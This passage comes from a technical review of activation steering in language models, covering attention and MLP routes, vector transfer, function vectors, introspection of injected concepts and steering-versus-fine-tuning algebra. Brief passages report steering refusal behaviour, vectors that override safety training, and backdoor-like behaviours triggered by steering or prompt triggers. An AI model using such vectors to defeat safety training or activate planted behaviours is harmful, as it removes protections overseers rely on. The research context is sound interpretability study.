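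*Small Vectors, Big Effects* derives this without normalisation. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, include the root-mean-square step and find that the direction of the added vector stays constant while its length varies from token to token. They call this vector the head's steering value vector. The result also depends on steering every position. If only token j receives αv, token t gets a fraction a_tj of the extra term.

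The attention pattern comes from scores between pairs of tokens. Write the score for tokens t and j as h_tᵀMhⱼ, where M combines the query and key matrices. With steering it becomes

h_tᵀMhⱼ + αvᵀMhⱼ + αh_tᵀMv + α²vᵀMv.

The last two terms are the same for every j, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Only αvᵀMhⱼ can change the attention pattern, by shifting attention towards earlier tokens whose keys match the query that v produces. In real models the cancellation is inexact, because of normalisation and because M usually depends on the distance between the two tokens. The algebra doesn't guarantee that αvᵀMhⱼ is small, so its effect has to be measured experimentally.

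An MLP block can turn one fixed vector into different changes in different contexts. The vector shifts each of the block's intermediate numbers by about the same amount at every token, but the block then applies a non-linear function, so the effect of the shift depends on the number's starting value. A number that rises from −5 to −4 still contributes almost nothing to the output, whereas one that rises from 0 to 1 now contributes.

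### One remaining block

The second-to-last layer is a convenient place to compare these routes, because the vector has only one block left to pass through. In the Qwen model, the vector trained there reached 36.9%, compared with 29.4% for the last-layer vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* inserts it at different points of the final block:

- After the whole block, where only the direct effect remains, it did about as well as the last-layer vector.
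- Between the attention and MLP blocks, it kept over half of its gain.
- In the query or key input of any single head, it had little effect.
- In the value input of one particular head, it closed the remaining gap.

By the derivation above, that head contributes a constant, so a vector added after attention could include it. The researchers trained a vector at that point and it reached 38.8%, so skipping attention did not reduce performance. Besides "To", the steered model favoured line breaks, the symbols that open a comment in Python code, and words for carrying out a procedure, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". The researchers suggest that these preferences may stop the model from finishing too early.

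The evidence from Llama is less clear. Inserting the vector after attention kept about 70% of the gain, but no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained for insertion after attention did about as well as one trained for insertion before it (19.9% versus 20.1%). This could mean that the original vector bypasses attention or that many heads each contribute a little.

### Which connections carry the effect

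These tests cover a single block and change one head at a time. Cheng and colleagues examined everything above the steering layer in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They steered refusal by adding the vector at one middle layer of each model. They treated the model as a network of connections, each carrying the output of one component to the input of a later one. Above the steering layer, Gemma has 8,790 of these connections and Qwen has 195,865.

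At each position where the steered and unsteered models preferred different tokens, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the gap between the two tokens' logits. They ranked the connections by this estimate, then let only the top-ranked ones carry steered values and reset all others to their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections (8% to 11%, depending on the model) were enough to recover 85% of steering's effect on the logit gap. The remaining 90% recovered almost none of it on their own.

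In Gemma and Llama, the difference-in-means vector and two trained vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, yet the connections important to their effects overlapped by around 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others, whereas random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. At least for this behaviour, quite different vectors added at one layer produced much the same computation.

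The most important connections mainly lead to MLP blocks and attention values:

| Model | MLP blocks | Attention values | Queries and keys | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (top 100) | 50% | 16% | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (top 1,000) | 52.8% | 31.9% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B (top 1,500) | 56.0% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 14.2% |

Queries and keys do not rank low for lack of connections. In Llama they receive 78% of all connections above the steering layer.

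Cheng and colleagues also blocked each route while the model wrote. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far at every step, stored its attention weights and forced the steered model to use them. This weakened steering by 8.83% on average. The loss ranged from 3% in Gemma to 15% in Llama, depending also on whether the vector was pushing towards refusal or away from it. Freezing the attention values instead cost 64%. Removing only the steering value vectors cost 47%, and removing the vector from the inputs of the MLP blocks cost about 45%. (The losses overlap, so they do not sum to 100%.)

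The unsteered model computed the frozen attention patterns from text that already contained the steered model's words, so attention could still respond to those words. The experiment removed only the vector's immediate influence on where each head attends.

The steering value vectors also help explain why a vector can look meaningless when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. One of the trained vectors for Gemma promoted only unrelated tokens, such as the Italian word for "disambiguation". After an attention head transformed the same vector, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "prevention". Another head counteracted the steering by removing related concepts from the residual stream.

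Most of the vector's entries were dispensable. The researchers ranked them by how strongly the output responded to each and set the lowest to zero. The vector kept most of its effect with about 85% of its entries removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Even when entries were deleted at random, the vector could lose about 40% of them and still work, so the signal is spread redundantly over many coordinates. With only 9 of its 3,072 entries left, the Llama difference-in-means vector still worked well in one direction but hardly at all in the other.

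Removing most of the vector's entries made it disturb the model more, as measured by perplexity on a sample of general text. Gemma's perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 84% of the entries removed.

In both studies, attention patterns mattered little, but the evidence is narrow. Cheng and colleagues tested one behaviour in models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they did not look inside the MLP blocks, where about half of the top connections lead. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* covers mathematics in two models and analyses only the last two layers in detail, although most steering is done in the middle layers. There is also at least one known exception, a trained vector that works through attention patterns and produces a behaviour only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

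### How one changed token alters the rest

So far the vector has changed only one prediction, but a single token can have a large effect on the text after it. Starting an answer with "To" raised accuracy by 10 points without any vector.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures how reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, affects its next-token probabilities. Qwen researchers gave the same text to an original 32-billion-parameter model and two versions of it trained with different methods, then compared the models' probabilities for each next token. There was almost no difference at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with the other. On average, the differences were largest near the start of an answer.

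They then let the original model write and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Accuracy rose towards the trained model's level as they replaced more tokens. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's answers erased the improvement. Although training had changed the model's weights, the gain depended on relatively few tokens. Not all training has such sparse effects, since ordinary fine-tuning on example answers altered many more positions.

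In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had a base model write the answers and added vectors at only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. This closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics accuracy between base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap between base models and models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Unlike adding a fixed vector, the method required running the trained model alongside the base model. The trained model's activations determined when to steer and which of 5 to 15 vectors to use.

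Steering can work even if it stops after the first step. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, added a vector only at the last token of the prompt, or there and at the next four tokens. They tried this on five tasks in four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The short intervention often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response, and it usually did less damage to the model's other abilities. In two of the tasks, the vector controlled how the model formatted its final answer, which came after a stretch of reasoning, long after the steering had ended.

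The effect could reach later tokens in two ways. First, an altered first word leads to an altered second word. Second, while generating, the program stores the model's keys and values for every token it has processed, so later tokens can attend to the steered token's altered state even if the words are unchanged. Zhu and Zhu point out that their experiments do not separate the two.

*VERS* (2026) separates the effect of the stored keys and values from the effect of the words already written. It steers a reasoning model at paragraph breaks, about 36 per answer, to stop it from doubting its own work. The original model began 41.8% of the sixth to tenth paragraphs of its answers with doubt, and the steered model began 0.4% that way. To isolate the stored keys and values, *VERS* fed 789 finished answers back through the model, once with the vector at the same paragraph breaks and once without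 it. The words were identical in both runs, so any difference at the other tokens had to come from the stored keys and values. The runs barely differed at those tokens. The ratio between the two runs had a median of 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

In that setting, almost the whole effect passed through the text. This fits the derivation for attention, in which a later token receives the vector's constant in proportion to the attention it gives to steered positions. The steered positions were paragraph breaks, which made up only 3% to 5% of the tokens, and a token that gives them 4% of its attention receives 4% of the constant. When a program steers every token, all the stored states contain the vector, and their influence could be much larger.

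Zhu and Zhu use the same proportionality to work out how strongly to steer one token instead of many. Suppose a later token gives 20% of its attention to a group of steered tokens, including 5% to one member of the group. If the attention weights stay the same, steering that one token four times as strongly adds the same amount through the value path as steering the whole group. In one of their models, the predicted strength came closest to reproducing the attention output of full steering. They warn that it may not be the best strength for controlling behaviour.

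### Moving a vector to a related model

If the effect depends on the layers above the vector, it should change when those layers change. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tests this by training vectors at all layers of one model and inserting them into another of the same size and family. The table gives some of the average accuracies, in percent. The last column shows the gain from the transferred vectors as a share of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors.

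| Model receiving the vectors | Source of the vectors | No vectors | Borrowed vectors | Own vectors | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | Base | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | Math | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Base | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Math | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 | −34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, base model's prompt format | Base | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 74% |
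| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, usual prompt format | Base | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −1% |

The paper concludes that the useful directions largely survive further training. The result for the 1.5-billion-parameter Instruct model supports this well, because the base model's vectors produced nearly all of the ten-point gain available. The percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model mean less because its own vectors added only 3 points. For that model, 55% is a gain of 1.7 points and −34% is a loss of 1 point.

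The borrowed vectors helped the Llama Instruct model a great deal when it was prompted in the base model's format, where it solved almost nothing without them. They did not help at all in its usual format. Much of the apparent transfer in Llama may therefore have been help with an unfamiliar format rather than with mathematics.

The same vector can also work in one model and fail in a related one. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning-trained model backtrack about as reliably as a vector computed from its own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Both models contained the direction, but only the reasoning-trained model used it to start backtracking.

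## Whether the vector only selects what the model already contains

The backtracking vector had an effect only in the model whose later layers had learned to use it. This fits the usual explanation of why steering works, which runs in three steps:

1. The model represents a concept, such as flattery or French, as a direction in its activations.
2. Later layers read that direction and adjust their own updates to it.
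3. Adding the direction by hand therefore makes those layers act as if the concept were present.

On this account, the weights contain everything needed to flatter or to write French, and the vector only selects it. That would explain why so few numbers can change so much of what the model writes. It would also mean that no vector can supply a fact or skill that the weights lack.

For the smallest changes, counting bits is nearly enough to show that they only select what the model already contains. Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters for school mathematics. Even at four bytes each, these hold only 416 bits, as much as 52 characters of plain text. Methods for solving school mathematics don't fit into 52 characters, so the model must already have had them. A steering vector for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B holds 65,536 bits at two bytes per number, or about 8,000 characters. That is enough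 for a good deal of new information, so the vector's size doesn't show whether it selects what the model already contains or adds something new.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers call the first step the linear representation hypothesis. If a vector d of length one stands for a concept, the dot product d · h measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation h, and adding αd raises that measure by α. Ostermann and colleagues connect the idea to earlier word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". They also describe a formal version from 2024 with two definitions, one based on detecting a concept with a linear classifier and one based on steering. The claim that a concept can be detected along a direction needs separate evidence from the claim that adding the direction produces the concept.

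The formal version also assumes that concepts can change independently if they don't interfere logically. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), which goes on to propose a different geometry, explains that such concepts would then have perpendicular directions under a suitable inner product. Steering towards French, for example, would not change how formal the text is.

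The directions that represent concepts in a real model overlap. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need many more concepts than that. Packing many concepts into overlapping directions is called superposition. If the directions for French and formality have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units of French also adds 3 units of formality. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a vector computed from a limited set of examples can also pick up other concepts that occur alongside the target.

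*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all are. Steering requires only that the concept being steered is approximately a direction, so a successful steering vector is not evidence for the strong version.

### A whole task in one vector

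Vectors for whole tasks provide some of the best evidence that later layers use such directions. A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", it continues with "Lima". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the model stores the task.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" first averaged the activations at the last token of many prompts that paired words with their opposites. It then added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, while the model processed a new word without any examples. GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

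To find which attention heads carried information about the task, they shuffled the answers in the example prompts so that the examples no longer revealed a rule. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. For GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

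Across six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", adding the vector for opposites raised how often the model gave an opposite from 2.4% to 52.7%. The effect dropped sharply when the vector was added in late layers, which suggests that the model carries out the task over several layers after that point.

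The same vector makes a model answer "Paris" for France and "Lima" for Peru. Todd and colleagues computed it by averaging, without fitting it to the answers, so the names of the capitals almost certainly came from the model's weights. The test also favoured this outcome because it included only questions that the model answered correctly after seeing ten examples. The result shows that a vector can select an ability the model has, but not whether a vector could do more than that.

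Whether a function vector works depends on the model and on the token it is taken from. In Qwen3 models, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) obtained effective function vectors mainly from key tokens such as the colon before the answer. The same approach did not get Gemma 3 models to perform the tasks without examples.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors by gradient descent instead of extracting them. When added to the last token at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 37.3% for function vectors and just under 80% for eight examples in the prompt. The low accuracy of function vectors may therefore be due to the extraction method rather than a limit on what one vector can trigger.

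They also examined how the later layers use the vector. Passing it through the value and output matrices of all later heads, and adding the summed outputs to the residual stream, restored much of the gain. Switching off the 10% of heads that mattered most lowered accuracy far more than switching off a random 10%. On a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, a single fitted matrix reproduced most of the vector's effect on the final state. Vectors added early pointed towards unrelated tokens, and the later layers rotated them towards the words "positive" and "negative".

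A task vector can select less than the whole task, however. Yang and colleagues took a vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and applied it to six other tasks. It scored between 0% and 1.3% on five of them. On the sixth, a similar task with the same labels, "true" and "false", it scored 46.2%, about the same as guessing. In that case the vector may have selected only the answer words.

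### Behaviours that no one specified

Training a vector on correct answers could put information from those answers into the vector. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* avoids this by using no answers. The method takes a single prompt, adds a vector at an early layer and trains the vector to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Some of the resulting vectors overrode the model's safety training, and others triggered hidden behaviours that earlier training had planted.

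The training goal specifies no behaviour and contains no target text. If the model still writes in a coherent new way, the pattern must come from its weights. This is stronger evidence that the vector selects something the model already contains than a vector trained on labelled answers can provide.

The best-known example of a concept found without labels is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) analysed the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, out of a very large set. One feature responded to the bridge. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that it did so for mentions in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek and for images, and that the model's answers began to focus on the bridge when the researchers turned the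 feature up.

Here the researchers detected the feature in ordinary activations before they steered with it, whereas researchers test most steering vectors only on whether they produce a behaviour. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to calling it a Golden Gate Bridge feature. By Anthropic's measure, a typical text on which the feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge, and the steering experiment held the feature at ten times the activation it reaches in text. Strong steering may therefore bring out one extreme meaning of a direction that the model ordinarily uses for something broader.

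### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a concept has exactly one direction, two perpendicular vectors can both affect it, because both can have a component along that direction. For example, suppose later layers use only the first of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and both add 1 to that coordinate.

In higher dimensions many more vectors can do this. The squared cosines between a direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors sum to at most 1, so ten such vectors can each have a cosine of about 0.32 with the direction that matters. Each has the full effect if it is about three times as long as a vector pointing along that direction.

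Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a related argument with calculus. For a small α, the change in the logits is approximately αJv, where the Jacobian J is a matrix that gives the response of each logit to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv.

Adding any multiple of v₀ to the steering vector then doesn't change the output, so we can't tell from the output which of these vectors is the "true" one. This argument is incomplete because J depends on the text, so a v₀ that has no effect for one prompt may have an effect for another.

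Their experiments cover five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. In the main test, they compared v alone with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length one. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. This is weak evidence, because the combined vector still contained all of v and random vectors usually have little effect.

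Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the test compares two steered outputs with each other, so two vectors that both had almost no effect would also produce similar outputs.

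Clearer cases come from vectors trained to make a frozen model write out a given text. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that vectors for the same text often end up far apart when training starts from different random values. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that equally good vectors could be nearly perpendicular even when training started from the same values and differed only in learning rate. Task vectors can be more consistent. Yang and colleagues trained each of theirs five times and got similar directions.

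All of this is consistent with selection, because several vectors can trigger the same later computation, as the very different refusal vectors did. But it weakens the common inference that if a vector makes a model polite, it must be the direction the model itself uses to represent politeness.

### Models that report an injected concept

The third step of the explanation treats an added vector as equivalent to a natural occurrence of the concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can distinguish the two. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one.

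In one trial, Lindsey injected the difference in activations between a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Other models did so less often.

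A model can also respond to an injected vector as if it were a natural state. In another test, Lindsey placed the unrelated word "bread" in the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but when Lindsey added a "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model called it intentional.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how open models, mainly the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, detect injections. With the standard prompt, this model never reported an injection when there was none. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to it and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Largely different components in later layers name the concept.

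The model detects injections at least partly by responding to the disturbance itself, so its detection circuit does not simply measure the amount of one concept. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model often detected, and for each pair steered with the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection in both directions. A natural mention of a concept need not cause the same disturbance.

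This ability depends on training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, reliable detection appeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Training one bias vector for Gemma raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the vector's training set, without a meaningful increase in false reports. The vector cannot have contained information about each of those concepts, so it seems to have strengthened a circuit that the model already had.

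### What a bias can do in principle

The evidence so far mostly supports selection, but it comes from trained language models. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, asked what biases can do in a network that has learned nothing. Their basic network has one hidden layer:

y(x) = Σᵢ Aᵢ φ(Bᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the input, Bᵢ and Aᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit i, and bᵢ is its bias. The function φ can be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. All the weights are random and frozen, and only the biases can change.

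The theorem applies to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any error limit and any risk of failure, both above zero, some finite number of hidden units is enough. With probability at least one minus that risk, a network that wide has a choice of biases that keeps the error within the limit on the whole set.

The proof starts from the classical result that a network with well-chosen weights can approximate the function. A wide enough random network will almost certainly contain close copies of all the units in that well-chosen network. Strongly negative biases then hold every other unit at zero, and the copies compute the function.

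This can require an enormously wide network. Suppose random weights lie between −1 and 1 and a copy has to match each weight to within 0.01. Each weight then has a 1% chance of matching. A unit with one input and one output has two weights, so about one unit in 10,000 will match. A unit that reads an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 785 weights, and the chance falls to 1 in 10¹⁵⁷⁰. Williams and colleagues therefore present the proof as showing that a wide enough network exists.

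In practice, far narrower networks worked. Williams and colleagues took one network with 32,000 hidden units, kept its random weights fixed, and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image tasks, such as recognising digits or clothing. The results were similar to those of full training, which adjusted about 25 million parameters, on most tasks, and significantly worse on only one. The frozen weights still mattered, since a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, failed to learn an oscillating signal from biases alone when its random weights were too small.

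Biases alone made a random network recognise digits, although it had learned nothing about them. The idea that a bias can only amplify what a network has learned is therefore an empirical claim about trained models and the vectors researchers add to them, not a mathematical truth. The theorem also makes selecting hard to distinguish from creating, because the biases in the proof only select units, yet the choice of which units to silence contains all the information about the task.

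A steering vector is more constrained than these biases. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding αv just before the first matrix W of an MLP block changes the input of its hidden units from Wh to Wh + αWv. The added term αWv acts as a bias on all 14,336 units, but v has only 4,096 entries, so it can't set each unit's bias independently.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that trained prefixes, which are extra vectors placed before the text, can't change how attention is divided among the text's tokens relative to one another. Prefixes can only add a bias to the attention output, so they can't teach a model tasks that need new attention patterns. This restriction doesn't fully apply to steering vectors, because their query term can shift attention between tokens, although this mattered little in the refusal experiments.

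*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simple example of such a limit. A network learned to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the best prediction is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The new task had only two kinds of coin, such as 20% and 80% heads. A prefix of ordinary flips changes the counts in the formula, but no change to the counts restricts the formula to those two kinds of coin. Trained prefixes improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, while changing the weights gave more flexibility.

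### A test with facts the model lacks

An experiment can separate selecting existing content from creating new content only if its task requires facts that are absent from the model. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one vector before the text as an extra input and trained it until a frozen model could reproduce a chosen passage. They measured the vector's contribution by calculating how many bits of uncertainty about the passage it removed. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

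| Text | Longest passage (tokens) | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Books, possibly in the training data | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The model can't have contained a list of several hundred random words, so their order must have come from the vector. These passages were shorter because the model could not guess any of the words from context, but the number of bits was similar. The claim that a vector can only select what the model already contains is therefore false if taken literally, at least for vectors supplied as input.

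A model's ability to reproduce a text doesn't show that it can use the information in it. Kuratov and colleagues counted a passage as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly when given the true preceding ones. Tarasov and colleagues found that the model often made mistakes when it had to continue from its own output, because an early error led to more. By lengthening the passage one token at a time, they obtained vectors that reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error.

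They then placed such a vector before the text it encoded and gave the model standard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell, and it collapsed almost entirely when the model had to write its answers freely. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vectors achieve exact recall through "brittle steering" and do not encode meaning the model can use. The frozen weights also limited how much text one vector could store, since deeper and wider models could reproduce more.

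A test with invented facts would show whether a steering vector can add usable knowledge. An experimenter could make up 200 countries, randomly assign each a made-up capital, and train one vector at a middle layer to make the model give the right answers. Without the vector, a model guessing among the 200 capitals would be right 0.5% of the time. For comparison, the experimenter could train a second vector on real countries whose capitals the model knows.

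If vectors only select what the model already contains, the second vector should also work for real countries left out of its training, while accuracy on the invented countries should stay near 0.5%. If the first vector produces the invented capitals, the experimenter could reword the questions or ask about something that requires the capital as an intermediate step. Correct answers to these new questions would mean that the vector had added knowledge the model can use. If the model answered correctly only in the original wording, the result would look more like the crammed texts.

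A single vector can probably store enough information, since matching 200 countries with 200 capitals takes about 1,500 bits, a third of what one input vector supplied for random words. But the same vector has to produce a different capital for each country, although nothing in the weights connects the two names. It could do this only by using accidental differences in how the frozen layers respond to each country, much as trained biases use random weights. Training a LoRA update with as few parameters on the same pairs would show whether a failure was due to the small number of parameters or to the use of a fixed vector.

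## When a steering vector and a weight change are the same intervention

Adding a steering vector is the same as changing a bias, which is one kind of weight change, although researchers usually contrast steering with changing the weights. LoRA and full fine-tuning differ because what they add to the output of a weight matrix depends on the input, so a fixed vector can match them only on some inputs or approximately.

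### The exact case

A weight matrix W with bias b turns an input h into Wh + b. Adding αv to the output gives

(Wh + b) + αv = Wh + (b + αv).

The left side is the steered computation, and the right side is the unsteered computation with a new bias. The two are equal for every h, so the model behaves identically under either. Xu and colleagues use this identity to describe steering and fine-tuning in one framework.

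Adding a steering vector to the residual stream is equivalent to adding the same vector as a bias on the MLP block's down-projection, because the model adds that matrix's output to the stream. But the bias acts on every token, so it can't reproduce steering that skips the prompt or applies only to the prompt's last token.

Most current models don't have this bias, so an engineer would have to add it as a new parameter. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) lists the biases of 18 open models. Thirteen have none in any layer, and the other five have them only on the query, key and value matrices. The two Gemma 2 models normalise the MLP block's output before adding it to the stream. A new bias on their down-projection would change the stream by a different amount for each token, so the engineer would have to add the constant after the normalisation.

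Changing the existing attention biases is a different intervention from adding a vector at the end of the layer. Changing the query bias shifts the attention pattern by an amount that depends on the keys. Changing the key bias also shifts the pattern in models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys, as all 18 do. Changing the value bias adds a constant to the stream, since the attention weights sum to one, but that constant also changes the output of the same layer's MLP block, in a different way for each token.

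Gröger and colleagues prove that no change to a layer's attention parameters can add the same non-zero vector to the layer's output for every possible input. They multiply the layer's input by larger and larger numbers. Normalisation cancels the multiplication, so the attention block adds the same vector as before. This vector becomes too small relative to the growing residual stream to affect the MLP block, so any constant added to the layer's output must come directly from attention. Adding this constant would then have to leave the MLP block's output unchanged for every input, which is possible only if that output is always the same. The proof does not apply to Gemma 2, and it rules out only exact equality over all possible activations, so a change to attention may still come close to adding a constant vector on real text.

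### Constant shifts and shifts that depend on the input

LoRA adds BAh to the output of a matrix, and full fine-tuning adds ΔWh. In the simplest LoRA update, of rank one, B is a single column p and A is a single row q, so

BAh = (q · h)p.

The direction p is the same for every input, but its strength, q · h, varies. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image generators, therefore describes a rank-one LoRA update as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. A rank-8 update has eight such directions, each with its own strength. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) suggests that the rows of A detect patterns in the activation and the columns of B push the activation in a direction suited to each pattern.

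An example with two coordinates shows the difference. Let W leave its input unchanged, let the bias be zero, and take the inputs (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The steering vector is (0, 2), and the rank-one updates all use p = (0, 1).

| Change | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Steering vector (0, 2) | (1, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| Rank-one update with q = (1, 1) | (1, 5) | (−1, 3) |
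| Rank-one update with q = (2, 0) | (1, 4) | (−1, 0) |
| Rank-one update with q = (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (−1, 4) |

The steering vector raises the second coordinate of both outputs by 2, so the difference between the outputs stays at (2, 0). With q = (1, 1), the update raises that coordinate by 3 for one input and by 1 for the other. With q = (2, 0), it raises the coordinate for one input and lowers it for the other. All these shifts lie along p. An unrestricted change to the matrix could move the two outputs to any two points, because neither input is a multiple of the other.

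The update with q = (0, 1) matches the steering vector exactly, but only because both inputs have a 2 in the second coordinate. For the input (0, −2), the vector would still add (0, 2), but the update would add (0, −2). A weight change can therefore match a steering vector on some inputs and add the opposite vector on others.

For a single non-zero input, a match always exists. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding a vector δ to the input h of a matrix W has the same effect as adding the rank-one matrix

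(Wδ)hᵀ / ‖h‖²

to W, and that this is the smallest change that works. They use the result to describe how earlier text in a prompt can act like a temporary change to the weights. In the example, with δ = (0, 2) and h = (1, 2), the formula gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.8). It adds (0, 2) to the first input, as intended, but only (0, 1.2) to the second. Each token would need its own matrix to match one fixed vector.

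In the other direction, averaging turns a weight change into a vector. If μ is the average input, then

ΔWh = ΔWμ + ΔW(h − μ).

The first term is the same for every input, so it is a steering vector at the output of the matrix. The second term varies with the input and averages to zero. Gröger and colleagues also show that the average squared length of the whole shift equals the squared length of the first term plus the average squared length of the second.

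The average input in the example is (0, 2). For q = (1, 1), the constant part is (0, 2), which is the steering vector in the table, and the varying part adds 1 for one input and subtracts 1 for the other. The constant part accounts for 80% of the update's average squared length (4 out of 5). For q = (2, 0), the constant part is zero, so the closest fixed vector to this update is the zero vector. Only experiments can show which case real fine-tuning resembles. Gröger and colleagues found that the constant part was by far the larger in trained LoRA updates.

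### Imitating a change inside an MLP block

So far we have considered changing a single matrix. Fine-tuning usually changes all the matrices of an MLP block at once, with a non-linear function between them. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work out how closely steering can imitate these changes when they are small.

They analyse the gated MLP block of models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It has two matrices that expand the activation, W_g and W_u, and a down-projection W_d:

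m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

MLP(h) = W_d m

The function φ is non-linear, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose fine-tuning changes the three matrices by ΔW_g, ΔW_u and ΔW_d. If these changes are small enough to ignore their products, the output changes by about

ΔW_d m + W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)].

Steering before the block adds a small vector δ to h and leaves the matrices alone. The output then changes by about

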